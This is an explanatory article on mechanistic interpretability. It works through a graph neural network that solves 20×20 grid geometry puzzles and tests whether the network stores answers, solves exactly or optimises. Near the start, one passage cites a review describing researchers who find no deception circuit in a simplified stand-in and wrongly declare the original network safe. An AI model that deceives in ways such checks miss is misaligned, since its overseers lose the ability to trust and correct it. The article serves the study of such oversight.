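# How researchers recover the algorithm a trained neural network uses, with geometry as the example

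## What it means to recover the algorithm inside a trained network

A neural network is a program made of very many simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the layout of the steps, and an automatic training process then uses examples to set the numbers that determine what the steps compute. Even when the trained network answers correctly, its makers may have no description of how it gets its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, adds the practical standard that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary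 inputs, or use that understanding to reach some other goal, such as controlling the network better.

A wrong account of a network's algorithm does harm when somebody relies on it. Some methods study a simplified stand-in for the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review written with AI safety in mind, describes a case in which researchers find no circuit for deception in the stand-in and declare the original network safe, even though the stand-in may only imitate the original's outputs.

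### Networks, weights and training

A network is made of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

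A network handles only numbers, so it represents each item, such as a word or a grid point, as a list of numbers (a vector) called its embedding. The running example is a network that solves geometry puzzles on a 20×20 grid, and each grid point has an embedding of 128 numbers. Those numbers are weights, so training sets them along with the network's other weights.

Training starts from random weights generated from a number called the seed. The program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It usually repeats this many times. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with different weights and different ways of doing the task.

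Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a researcher can record every weight and activation in a network. They attribute the difficulty of understanding the network to its complexity, not to hidden information.

A graph neural network (GNN) works on items joined by links. Each item has a vector, which the network recomputes in every round from the vectors of the item's neighbours. *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) uses a GNN whose items are points and constraints. A constraint is a statement that fixes a relation between points, such as M(A, B, C), which means that B is the midpoint of A and C. In each round, the network updates each constraint's vector using the vectors of its points, in order. Then it updates each point's vector using the sum of the vectors of the constraints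 that include that point. Points with known positions keep the same vectors. Unknown points start with random vectors, and after the last round a final layer turns each unknown point's vector into a choice among the 400 grid positions.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, the pieces that make up a text or a written-out problem, and each token has a vector. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and ordinary units then process each position separately. A layer usually has several attention heads that work in parallel. Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, and Mojžíšek and colleagues also trained a six-layer one on their geometry puzzles. Each puzzle is written as a line of constraints followed by the name of the point to locate. Each layer of their transformer has its own weights, whereas their GNN applies the same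 update repeatedly.

Researchers often want to explain only one of the things a network does, and they claim that a particular circuit is responsible for it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components together with the connections among them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) formally define it as a subgraph of the network that contains at least one path from input to output. This definition is easy to meet, so the claim that a circuit is responsible for a behavior needs testing. The tests can also be wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard score can rank a circuit above an equally large one that reproduces the network better.

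### Function and algorithm

Two procedures compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. The algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities that a procedure computes between input and output, so two procedures can compute the same function with different algorithms. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a cash register, using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description. The first level is what the register does, which is add. The second is how it adds. It might work in decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying tens, or it might work in binary. The third is the hardware, and either method can run on gears or silicon.

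Researchers already have a complete description of a neural network at the lowest level, because the weights specify every multiplication. A patient person could follow them step by step and get every answer right, but would learn almost nothing. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) place the missing description between the weights and the input-output function. It is an algorithm simple enough for people to follow but still true of the network. They warn against "just-so" stories, meaning neat algorithms with no connection to the network's internal workings.

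The midpoint constraint is an example of how two very different algorithms can compute the same function. A 20×20 grid has 400 points and 160,000 ordered pairs (A, C). The midpoint of a pair lies on the grid only if the two horizontal coordinates are both even or both odd, and the same goes for the vertical ones. Ten of the twenty coordinates are even and ten are odd, which leaves 10×10 + 10×10 = 200 combinations in each direction and 200×200 = 40,000 pairs, including 400 in which A and C coincide. One program could store the 40,000 answers in a table and look them up. Another could compute (A+C)/2. Both give (5, 7) for the points (2, 4) and (8, 10), and because they agree on all 40,000 pairs, their answers on those pairs cannot show which program produced them.

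The formula and the table are still different programs. The formula still works on a 30×30 grid, but the table has no entry for any pair that reaches beyond the old edge. Damaging one table entry would spoil one answer, while damaging the part of the formula that adds would spoil thousands. The table's size doesn't rule it out, because the embeddings of the 400 grid positions alone contain 51,200 numbers. There are also so few pairs that a long training run could show the network all of them, in which case either program could get a perfect score on new puzzles.

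### Four grades of match

The claim that a network "uses" some procedure can therefore mean several things, some much stronger than others. Four grades of match are worth keeping apart:

1. Same outputs on tested inputs. The procedure and the network agree on every input that somebody tried.
2. Same outputs on all inputs. They agree on every input in a stated range, such as the 40,000 midpoint pairs.
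3. Same intermediate quantities. For each quantity that the procedure computes on the way, there is a fixed rule for reading its value off the network's activations, and the readings come out right.
4. Same response to changes. When a researcher alters one of those quantities inside the network, the output changes as the procedure predicts.

An extracted procedure can match the network on every input tested and still differ from it on others. Suppose the procedure gets 40 of the 40,000 pairs wrong. A researcher who checks 1,000 pairs at random has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no errors. The problem is harder when the untested inputs are of a different kind from the tested ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes simplified versions of trained models that behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of input but diverged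 from them on unfamiliar ones, such as programming languages absent from training. Often the simplified version did worse than the original, so a researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underrated the model.

Even if two procedures agree on every input, they may compute different intermediate quantities. This is true of the table and the formula, but it can also be true of two formulas. A + (C−A)/2 always equals (A+C)/2, but for the points (2, 4) and (8, 10), the first formula computes the difference (6, 6) along the way, while the second computes the sum (10, 14). In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with identical input-output statistics at the delay at which they respond. One has units that feed back into each other, and the other is a one-way chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay gives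 no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

That pair was constructed rather than trained, but the same work includes a similar result for trained networks. Thirty recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a running state) learned to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

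*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations layer by layer. Researchers often write just "faithfulness" when they mean the behavioural kind, so it helps to check.

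A network can compute the same intermediate values as an algorithm without using them to produce its answer. Imagine a network that computes the sum A+C and stores it in some of its activations, but takes its answer from a table. A researcher who read those activations would find the correct sum every time and might well conclude that the network averages A and C. Researchers can test whether the network uses the sum by overwriting it. While the network processes the original pair, whose sum is (10, 14), they replace that sum with (12, 16), the sum of (4, 4) and (8, 12). The answer will change from (5, 7) to (6, 8) if the network halves the sum, and stay at (5, 7) if it doesn't use the sum. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers score a proposed algorithm by the percentage of swaps on which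 it and the network respond the same way, with 100% for an exact match.

Real networks can contain information that they don't use. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) applies probes to a transformer that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The probes predicted the partner's expertise best from layer 8, but intervening on that information there had no effect on the output. Interventions began to have an effect only near layer 36. Activations can also affect the output even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing certain middle-layer activations in an image model that counts objects flipped the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.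 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel in the brain. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that researchers need readings as well as swaps, because the usual swap score measures only the final output and not the intermediate values. Two of their conditions for a valid interpretation compare the procedure's intermediate values with the network's. Two more replace steps of the network with the corresponding steps of the procedure and require the output to stay the same. Each condition allows failures on a small share of inputs, and each has one version for single steps and another for the whole run up to a given step. The whole-run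 version matters because errors can add up across steps. If ten steps are each right 99% of the time, the run could, at worst, be right only 90% of the time.

### Two ways of searching

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding a candidate procedure. In reverse engineering, a researcher divides the network into components, describes what each one does and tests the description. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher first proposes a role, then looks for components that fill it. For example, someone reverse engineering the geometry network might pick one number in the point vectors and investigate what makes it rise and fall. Someone using the concept-based strategy might guess that the network stores each point's horizontal coordinate and train a probe to find it.

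Researchers who search a network for a given role can find only what they thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. It had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a probe for carried digits would presumably have missed it.

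Starting from the components is also difficult, because the parts engineers name, such as units, heads and layers, may not match the parts of the algorithm. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. People also read familiar ideas into whatever they look at. A common way to describe a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. According to the review, this often yields a plausible description even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the space of activations.

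With either strategy, more than one explanation can pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from the network's components, they found many circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. Starting from candidate algorithms, they tested only two, and each scored 100% on interchange interventions at more than one place in the network. Even if a network has a single ideal explanation in its internal structure, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, the standard tests could not identify it for the XOR network. Fewer explanations might pass on a richer task with more intermediate quantities to check, but nobody can list all the candidates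 for a large network to find out.

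## A network that solves geometry puzzles, and what its answers reveal

A short program can solve the puzzles in Mojžíšek and colleagues' study exactly, which makes their network a convenient test case. A researcher can work through a puzzle by hand using the program's procedure, then compare the network's successes and mistakes with the procedure's results.

### The puzzles and their exact rules

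Each puzzle describes a hidden figure on the 20×20 grid through a list of constraints. One kind of constraint, P, places a point, so P(A, [5, 2]) puts A in column 5 and row 2, counting from zero. The other four kinds relate points to each other.

| Constraint | Meaning | Points needed | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(A, B, C) | B is the midpoint of A and C | 2 | B = (A+C)/2 |
| T(A, B, C, D) | The step from C to D equals the step from A to B | 3 | D = C + (B−A) |
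| S(A, B, C, D) | The points are the corners of a square, in a fixed order | 2 | Turn B−A by 90 degrees to get s; then C = B+s and D = A+s |
| R(A, B, C, D) | C and D are mirror images in the line through A and B | 3 | D = A + 2k(B−A) − (C−A), where k = (C−A)·(B−A) / (B−A)·(B−A) |

The dot in the last rule means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The unknown point isn't always the last one listed, so the rules also have to be solved for other points. For example, if the missing point of a midpoint constraint is C, then C = 2B − A.

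A program generates the puzzles. It makes a random plan of constraints in which some depend on others, then fixes just enough points for the first constraints to have a unique answer. A general-purpose solver called Z3 works out the remaining positions. The program discards figures that are too big for the grid and places each of the others at random on it. The network receives the constraints and the known points, and is trained to predict the positions of the rest.

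Because the constraints depend on one another, a network can't handle each one separately. Mojžíšek and colleagues point out that it could arrange four unknown points in a perfect square and still be wrong if an earlier translation had already fixed the position of one corner.

### One puzzle worked by hand

The worked example has eight points, A to H. A is at [5, 2], B is at [2, 2] and C is at [4, 3]. The constraints are T(A, B, C, D), S(B, D, E, F) and S(B, F, G, H).

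1. The step from A to B is (−3, 0). Adding it to C gives D = [1, 3].
2. The side from B to D is (−1, 1). A quarter turn counterclockwise changes (x, y) into (−y, x), so the turned side is (−1, −1). Adding it to D gives E = [0, 2], and adding it to B gives F = [1, 1].
3. The side from B to F is (−1, −1), which a quarter turn changes into (1, −1). Adding that to F gives G = [2, 0], and adding it to B gives H = [3, 1].

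D has a point depth of 1, because one constraint determines it. E and F have a depth of 2, and G and H have a depth of 3.

The quarter turn needs a direction, and the published examples don't all use the same one. The puzzle above lists the corners of its squares counterclockwise. A one-line example for the transformer lists them clockwise, with corners [0, 0], [0, 1], C and D, where D is [1, 0]. In a printed log from another experiment, the first corner is diagonally opposite the fourth. Anyone comparing a trained network with the exact square rule therefore first has to find out which order its training puzzles used.

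### How the network processes a puzzle

The network receives each point as a vector from a table of 400, not as coordinates. Point A, at position [5, 2], has the number 5 + 20×2 = 45, so it enters the network as row 45 of the table. The vectors normally start out random, but training arranges them rather like the grid.

In each round, the network updates the constraints before the unknown points. For T(A, B, C, D), it joins the vectors of A, B, C and D end to end and feeds the resulting 512 numbers to an update function that all translations share. Squares, midpoints and reflections each have their own update function. D's new vector then depends on the sum of the translation's and the first square's constraint vectors, while G's depends only on the second square's. After 15 rounds, the network takes the dot product of each unknown point's vector with every row of the table and answers with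 the position whose row scores highest.

The update functions are LSTMs (long short-term memory units), which carry a second list of numbers from round to round as memory. With a simpler unit without this memory, validation accuracy never exceeded 40%. The simpler unit is also less powerful in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that the memory matters. Still, the network may well keep intermediate quantities in the memory, outside the vectors that points and constraints exchange.

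### Accuracy on familiar and harder puzzles

Mojžíšek and colleagues trained the network on 270,000 puzzles and held back another 30,000 of the same kind for validation. These puzzles have an average of four constraints and a maximum of 16. They also made a harder test set of 30,000 puzzles, with 8 to 26 constraints and an average of 14.2. The average depth is 7.0 in the harder set, up from 2.9 in the training and validation puzzles.

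| Puzzles and rounds | Points right | Whole puzzles right | Whole puzzles right, 10 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, 15 rounds | 99.55% | 98.93% | – |
| Harder test, 15 rounds | 96.07% | 76.74% | 80.93% |
| Harder test, 23 rounds | 98.51% | 93.62% | 95.37% |
| Harder test, best round for each puzzle | 99.04% | 96.14% | 97.46% |

The network fully solves more than 98% of the validation puzzles. The study's text gives the figure as 98.1% and its table gives 98.93%, without explaining the difference.

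The last row assumes an oracle that picks the best stopping round for each puzzle, up to round 50. A program could replace the oracle by checking each round's answer against the puzzle's constraints and stopping at the first one that satisfies them all. It would solve the same puzzles because each puzzle has only one solution.

The obvious candidates for the algorithm behind these scores are stored answers, an exact solver and an optimiser. Mojžíšek and colleagues suggest that the network resembles an optimiser, but they didn't set out to test the three against each other, so we mostly have to infer which ones their results rule out.

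### Stored answers

The network is unlikely to have memorised whole puzzles. Mojžíšek and colleagues estimate that there are at most about 10^26 puzzles with two squares and two translations, because the constraints need ten known points in total and each can be in 400 places. The true number is smaller, since constraints share points, but 270,000 training puzzles can't have covered much of it. The harder test set provides more direct evidence. Some of its puzzles have more constraints than any training puzzle, and most are far bigger than the typical training puzzle, yet the network places 98.5% of the points correctly after 23 rounds.

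A separate table for each type of constraint is much harder to rule out. From the published shares of the four types, we can roughly estimate how many examples of each the training puzzles contained, and we can use geometry to count the cases that fit on the grid.

| Constraint | Share of training constraints | Approximate number of examples | Possible cases on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 41.7% | 450,000 | 53,200 |
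| Midpoint | 26.7% | 288,000 | 40,000 |
| Translation | 18.8% | 203,000 | 28.5 million |
| Reflection | 12.9% | 139,000 | over 3 million |

(The figure for squares counts tilted ones and allows any corner to come first. The figure for reflections counts only horizontal and vertical mirror lines.)

On average, the training puzzles contained about eight examples of each possible square and seven of each possible midpoint. The generator doesn't sample them evenly, so some may never have appeared, but a network that had only memorized the squares and midpoints would still do very well.

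For translations, however, the training puzzles can have included at most 1 in 140 of the possible cases, and a full table of answers would need about 19 entries for every weight in the network. The network could use smaller tables, for instance by looking up the step from A to B and then looking up where that step leads from C. But it would then be computing an intermediate quantity, the step, just as the formula does, rather than using a plain list of answers.

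Two other results are relevant but not decisive. In an earlier version of the study, Mojžíšek and colleagues trained on 70,000 puzzles and varied the types of constraint. The network solved 84.7% of whole puzzles with only squares and translations, 71.8% when they added midpoints, and 38% when they also added reflections. So it doesn't seem to learn geometry in a general way that makes the next rule easier to learn. This is consistent with the network using tables, but also with it learning a separate formula for each type of constraint, and the reflection formula is the most complicated of the four.

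The other result is evidence against the network using tables. When Mojžíšek and colleagues started the 400 position vectors from the true coordinates instead of random numbers, the network reached 90% accuracy within 10 passes through the training data rather than almost 50, although the random start had caught up by 100 passes. Starting from the coordinates would help a network learn arithmetic on positions, at least for some of the constraints, but wouldn't help it fill in a table of unrelated entries.

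### Solving one constraint at a time

The hand calculation is an exact step-by-step solver, and the network's loop could run one too. Each round passes information from a point to its constraints and then to the other points in them, so an exact solver could resolve at least one more constraint along every chain per round. No test puzzle has a depth above 14, so such a solver would finish them all within 15 rounds.

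The network gets 23% of them wrong after 15 rounds. It places over 90% of points correctly at depths 2 and 3, but fewer than 20% at depth 10 or more. The network therefore isn't an exact solver that takes one round per constraint.

A slower solver might still fit the results. If each constraint took two rounds, the solver would reach depth 7 after 15 rounds and depth 11 after 23, which would explain why extra rounds help so much. But accuracy after 15 rounds would then drop sharply, with nearly every point correct through depth 7 and hardly any correct beyond it. The reported decline is gradual, though a solver that needed more rounds for some constraints than for others would also produce a gradual decline.

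Mojžíšek and colleagues conclude from the depth figures that the length of the chains fundamentally limits the network. The evidence seems weak, because they measured success by depth only at 15 rounds, and eight more rounds cut the share of failed puzzles from 23.3% to 6.4%. Much of the apparent depth limit is probably due to too few rounds. Measuring success by depth at 23 rounds would show how much of the limit remains.

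*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, a 2021 study of recurrent networks, which apply the same step repeatedly, reports that networks trained on easy problems could solve harder ones when they ran for more steps than in training. The aim was to find networks that had learned a scalable method rather than a memorised mapping from inputs to outputs. The geometry network's gains from extra rounds fit that picture, since more rounds would not help a network that had only memorised finished puzzles. But the gains show only that the network does useful work in later rounds, and many different methods would do that.

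The random starts are stronger evidence against the network being an exact solver. In the hand calculation, D depends only on A, B and C. An exact solver would ignore the random vectors that the unknown points start with, because it would use a point only after working out where it is. But trying ten starts instead of one raises the share of solved puzzles from 76.74% to 80.93% at 15 rounds, with most of the improvement coming from the first five starts. So the starting vectors affect the answer on at least some puzzles.

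Most of the network's wrong answers lie close to the right position, so they look more like the result of imprecise arithmetic than of a wrong rule. An exact solver that misapplied a rule would often miss by more. If it turned the first square of the worked puzzle the wrong way, it would put E at [2, 4] instead of [0, 2], and the error would grow with the size of the square. If it subtracted the translation step instead of adding it, it would put D six columns away from the right position.

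A step-by-step procedure could still produce near misses if its steps are inexact. The network outputs the position whose vector matches best. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, a small error can make it output a neighbour instead, whatever algorithm it used. Small errors might also accumulate along a chain, which would explain the gradual decline with depth.

The errors also seem to cluster in the same puzzles. Suppose a test puzzle has 14 unknown points, roughly one per constraint, which is probably an underestimate. With 96.07% of points right, the network would solve about 57% of whole puzzles if errors were independent. It actually solves 76.74%. One wrong point may cause errors in the points that depend on it, and some puzzles may also be harder than others. The totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

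### Settling on a solution

An optimiser instead begins with a guess for every unknown point, measures how badly the guesses violate the constraints, and repeatedly moves the points to reduce the violation. Mojžíšek and colleagues mention a hand-written program that draws diagrams for olympiad geometry problems this way.

In the worked puzzle's translation, if D starts at [9, 9] and moves half of the remaining distance to its correct position in each round, it reaches (5, 6) after one round and (2, 3.75) after three, when the nearest grid position is [2, 4]. After five rounds it is at (1.25, 3.19), and the nearest grid position is the correct one, [1, 3]. If the program stops too early, its answer is close but wrong. E and F depend on D, so they can't settle until D has, and points further down the chain of dependencies take even longer. When several constraints affect the same points, the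 starting guesses can matter too. The geometry network shows all of this behavior.

The idea that the geometry network is an optimiser comes partly from work on an earlier network. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, studied a GNN that judges whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. They argue that the network turns this yes-or-no question into an optimisation problem, and they found similarities between its behaviour and two approximation algorithms. One is based on semidefinite programming. It represents each true-or-false variable as a vector and adjusts the vectors to satisfy as many parts of the formula as possible. The other is belief propagation, in which variables and constraints exchange estimates of how likely each value is. Because the two algorithms are quite different,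 these similarities were not enough to identify which one the network might be using.

The geometry network's accuracy peaks at around 23 to 25 rounds and then falls, because further rounds undo more correct solutions than they produce. This is evidence against the network being the simplest kind of optimiser. A solved puzzle has no violation left to reduce, so an optimiser of that kind should stay at a solution once it settles there, however long it runs.

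Training may explain the fall. Mojžíšek and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training between about 5 and 25, with 15 the most common and 25 making up less than 1% of cases. Training did not reward the network for holding a solution beyond that range, and the decline starts at about the point where the range ends. So the network could behave like an optimiser within the range and drift beyond it. The decline does rule out the stronger claim that the correct figures are resting points of the update, which the network would never leave however many more rounds it ran.

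Other researchers call this kind of decline "overthinking", and have found that some looped networks avoid it. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared networks that receive the original problem only at the start with networks that receive it again at every step. Some of the first group collapsed when they ran for too long, but the second group kept their accuracy and seemed to converge to a fixed point, as one would expect of an optimiser that reaches a solution and stays there.

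The geometry network declines even though by that standard it should have been safe, since every constraint that includes a known point reuses that point's fixed vector in every round. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, report something similar in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. The models had to follow chains of facts, such as finding the spouse of a song's performer. Running the layers more often than in training let them follow longer chains, but at every chain length the right answer's margin over the alternatives peaked and then shrank. Varying the number of repetitions in training only slowed the decline, and feeding the input back in at each repetition didn't solve the problem either. Because a similar decline occurs outside geometry, it is weak evidence about which algorithm the geometry network uses in its first 25 rounds.

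### The transformer's weaker scores

The transformer did far worse than the GNN on the same kind of puzzle, although it has 3.4 times as many weights. It reached 90% accuracy only on a 10×10 grid with at most two constraints. On the 20×20 grid with up to six constraints, it placed about 30% of points correctly. The GNN exceeded 90% accuracy on 80×80 grids in experiments that used only squares and translations.

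One possible reason is that the transformer has six layers with separate weights, so it can't reuse a rule learned in one layer in the layers that follow. Kohli and colleagues make this argument about chains of facts. In their two-step test with facts that training had never combined, an ordinary transformer failed completely, and a looped one succeeded. The explanation is plausible for geometry too, but when Mojžíšek and colleagues tried a transformer that repeats a single layer, it did worse than the one with separate weights, so looping alone evidently wasn't enough.

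The researchers also trained the transformer to write out its steps. A simple program solved each puzzle in the exact order and logged each constraint, its known points and the positions that followed from them. The transformer learned to imitate these logs, and its accuracy rose to about 50% of points. The algorithm is visible at the level of whole constraints, because the training logs dictated it, but how the transformer gets from the known corners of a square to the next two is still hidden. Since half the points were still wrong, having to do a whole chain in one pass can't be the transformer's only difficulty. It probably also has trouble with the single steps.

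### What the answers leave open

More behavioral tests could rule out some of the candidate algorithms. A bigger grid would test whether the network uses a table of midpoints, but the network can handle only 400 positions. A researcher could instead leave certain midpoints out of training entirely and test the network on those.

Puzzles with contradictory constraints would also help distinguish an optimiser from a step-by-step solver. If one constraint put D at [1, 3] and another put it at [5, 3], an optimiser might place D somewhere in between, whereas a step-by-step solver would presumably use whichever constraint it resolved first. The generator makes only puzzles with a consistent solution, so the published results contain no such cases.

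The direction of the near misses might also help show whether the network uses coordinates. A network could handle translations without them, by doing arithmetic on the position numbers. In the worked puzzle, C, B and A have the numbers 64, 42 and 45, and 64 + 42 − 45 = 61, which is the number of [1, 3]. This method always gives the right answer when the result lies on the grid. It works for midpoints too, but the quarter turn in a square requires separate columns and rows. A small error in the position number would shift the answer along its row, since moving up one row takes a change of 20. A network that computes with separate coordinates should miss along both rows and columns. The study reports how far the wrong answers lie from the right ones but not in which direction.

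Two formulas for the same function, such as D = C + (B−A) and D = B + (C−A), give the same answer to every puzzle. In the worked puzzle, both give [1, 3], but the first adds the step (−3, 0) to C and the second adds (−1, 1) to B. Because the answers always match, a researcher has to look at the network's activations to find out which formula it computes, if either.

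## What the geometry network's internal states show

A researcher can record everything the geometry network computes, but the record is long. In the worked puzzle, each of the five unknown points and three constraints has a vector of 128 numbers that changes in every round. Over 15 rounds that makes 15,360 numbers, and the LSTM memories double the total. To tell whether the network adds the step B−A or the step C−A, researchers must first reduce those numbers to something a person can read. Mojžíšek and colleagues did this with two kinds of projection, which turn vectors into pictures, and with probes.

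### Projections and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers plot the vectors along the first two or three of these directions, called components. PCA is linear, which means that each plotted coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original 128 numbers. It can't bend a flat sheet of points, so a sheet that looks curved in the plot is also curved in the original space. PCA also gives the share of the variation along each component, which shows how much the plot leaves out. Its main weakness is that vectors that differ only in the omitted directions land on the same spot.

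UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that linked points stay close together. This can flatten a curved sheet of points. Neighbours in the picture are usually neighbours in the original space, but angles, long distances and the overall shape are much less reliable, and the axes have no meaning.

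A researcher trains a probe on activations labelled with the quantity of interest, then tests it on activations not used in training. A high score means that the activations contain the information in a form that this probe can extract. A low score could mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. A more powerful probe risks computing the quantity from pieces of information that the network itself never combines.

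### The grid of position vectors

Mojžíšek and colleagues call the 400 fixed position vectors static embeddings. The vectors of the unknown points, which change in every round, are dynamic embeddings.

When projected into three dimensions with UMAP, the static embeddings form a round cloud at the start of training, then a U-shaped sheet, and finally a flat sheet with neighbouring positions side by side. The network receives positions only as row numbers, so nothing in its input indicates that [5, 2] is next to [6, 2]. It can learn this only from which answers go with which constraints.

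Under PCA, the fully trained sheet is curved like a cup. After 10 passes through the training data, the first two components account for most of the variation, but after 200 passes the variation is spread over about five components. Patches of 4×4 positions still look like small regular grids, so the sheet is nearly flat locally and bends over its whole width.

The study's appendix describes the embeddings as lying on a curved surface in a space of many dimensions. This is more accurate than the conclusion, which places them within a "2D subspace", because a subspace is flat by definition. The curved surface is two-dimensional only in the loose sense that the surface of the globe is. Two numbers locate any place on the globe, but its surface doesn't fit in a plane. The UMAP picture looks flat, but this isn't evidence against the curve, since UMAP tends to flatten curved sheets.

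Some bending is necessary because the network picks the position whose row has the highest dot product with the point's vector, and the final layer adds nothing else to the scores. If each row held just the position's two coordinates, a point vector of (5, 2) would score 5×5 + 2×2 = 29 against the row for [5, 2], but 5×19 + 2×19 = 133 against the row for [19, 19]. On any flat grid the scores rise steadily in one direction, so only a corner can have the highest score without a tie.

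If each row also has a third number, −(x²+y²)/2, and the point vector has a third number of 1, the row for [5, 2] scores 14.5, its four neighbours score 14 and [19, 19] scores −228. The third number bends the sheet into a dome. The real network may use a different curve. Three dimensions would be enough for the readout, so it doesn't explain why the variation spreads over five.

The bend also means that adding and subtracting rows may not be enough to solve translations. In the worked puzzle, C + B − A is (1, 3, −2) with the three-number rows, and the row that scores highest against it belongs to [19, 19] rather than [1, 3]. A network with rows like these would need another step to correct the third number.

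When Mojžíšek and colleagues started the rows from the true coordinates, the results fit this account. The rows began perfectly flat, but their curvature grew during training until it was similar to that of the randomly started rows. The first two components stayed dominant, though, so the two networks ended up with different arrangements.

That experiment is also better evidence that a grid helps the network learn than any picture is. When the researchers changed the arrangement, the network reached 90% accuracy in about a fifth of the training time. Starting from coordinates also worked with a wider range of training settings. With random starts, accuracy stayed at around 90% even after 200 passes when the network processed more puzzles per weight update. The experiment doesn't show what the trained network does with the grid.

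Mojžíšek and colleagues call the grid "not that unexpected". The network's answers depend on the similarity between vectors and have to satisfy geometric relations, so it is natural for the vectors to reflect the geometry. The grid is also limited evidence of how the network finds its answers, because a network that had memorised a table of midpoints might arrange its positions in a grid too. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), networks that only had to memorise which nodes of a graph are linked, such as nodes in a ring, formed embeddings that reflected the shape of the graph, and a 20×20 grid is also a graph. This happened even without explicit pressure towards simple solutions, and small random starting vectors made it more pronounced.

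The transformer's position vectors also form a grid under UMAP, at least on the 10×10 grid where it could solve small puzzles. The transformer has neither constraint vectors nor a repeated update, so it presumably solves the puzzles differently from the GNN. We therefore can't tell from the UMAP grid alone which algorithm either network uses.

### One puzzle, round by round

The dynamic embeddings are more informative because they change while the network solves a puzzle. After each round, Mojžíšek and colleagues converted every unknown point's vector into the closest grid position and drew the figure.

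The main example, from a network trained on a 30×30 grid, has two translations and two squares. F is at [12, 9], D is at [14, 12], and C and E are both at [12, 14]. The step from F to D is (2, 3), so the first translation moves E by (2, 3) and puts G at [14, 17]. The second translation moves A, at [6, 15], by the step from C to G, which is also (2, 3), and puts H at [8, 18]. G and H then determine the other corners of the first square, I and J. J and the known point B determine the other corners of the second square, K and L.

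The network gets G right first, then H, then both squares. The squares begin as uneven quadrilaterals and gradually become exact. The second does so later because it depends on J. The whole process takes about 13 rounds, although the longest chain has only four constraints.

The order in which the points settle is not enough to distinguish a step-by-step solver from an optimiser, because in both a point can't settle before the points it depends on. The uneven quadrilaterals fit an optimiser better. An exact solver would wait until it had G and H, then place I and J at once to form a perfect square, whereas the network seems to have rough positions for I and J early on and then improve them.

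The drawings slightly exaggerate the gradual improvement because they give every unknown point a grid position in every round, even when its vector is still close to random and doesn't represent any position. A step-by-step solver with imprecise steps might also draw rough squares before exact ones. Mojžíšek and colleagues show the same improvement in three more examples, which have four to six constraints each and include midpoints and reflections. They picked these mainly because they were easy to see. Puzzles with long chains, where the network often fails, would be a better test.

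The researchers also made UMAP pictures of the dynamic embeddings without converting them into grid positions. Each round had its own picture, which included the static embeddings. The unknown points start far from the sheet of grid positions and move into it, mostly within the first five rounds. The researchers also measured shapes in these pictures, such as how equal a square's sides were and how close its corners were to 90 degrees. The measurements indicate that the figures become more regular over the rounds.

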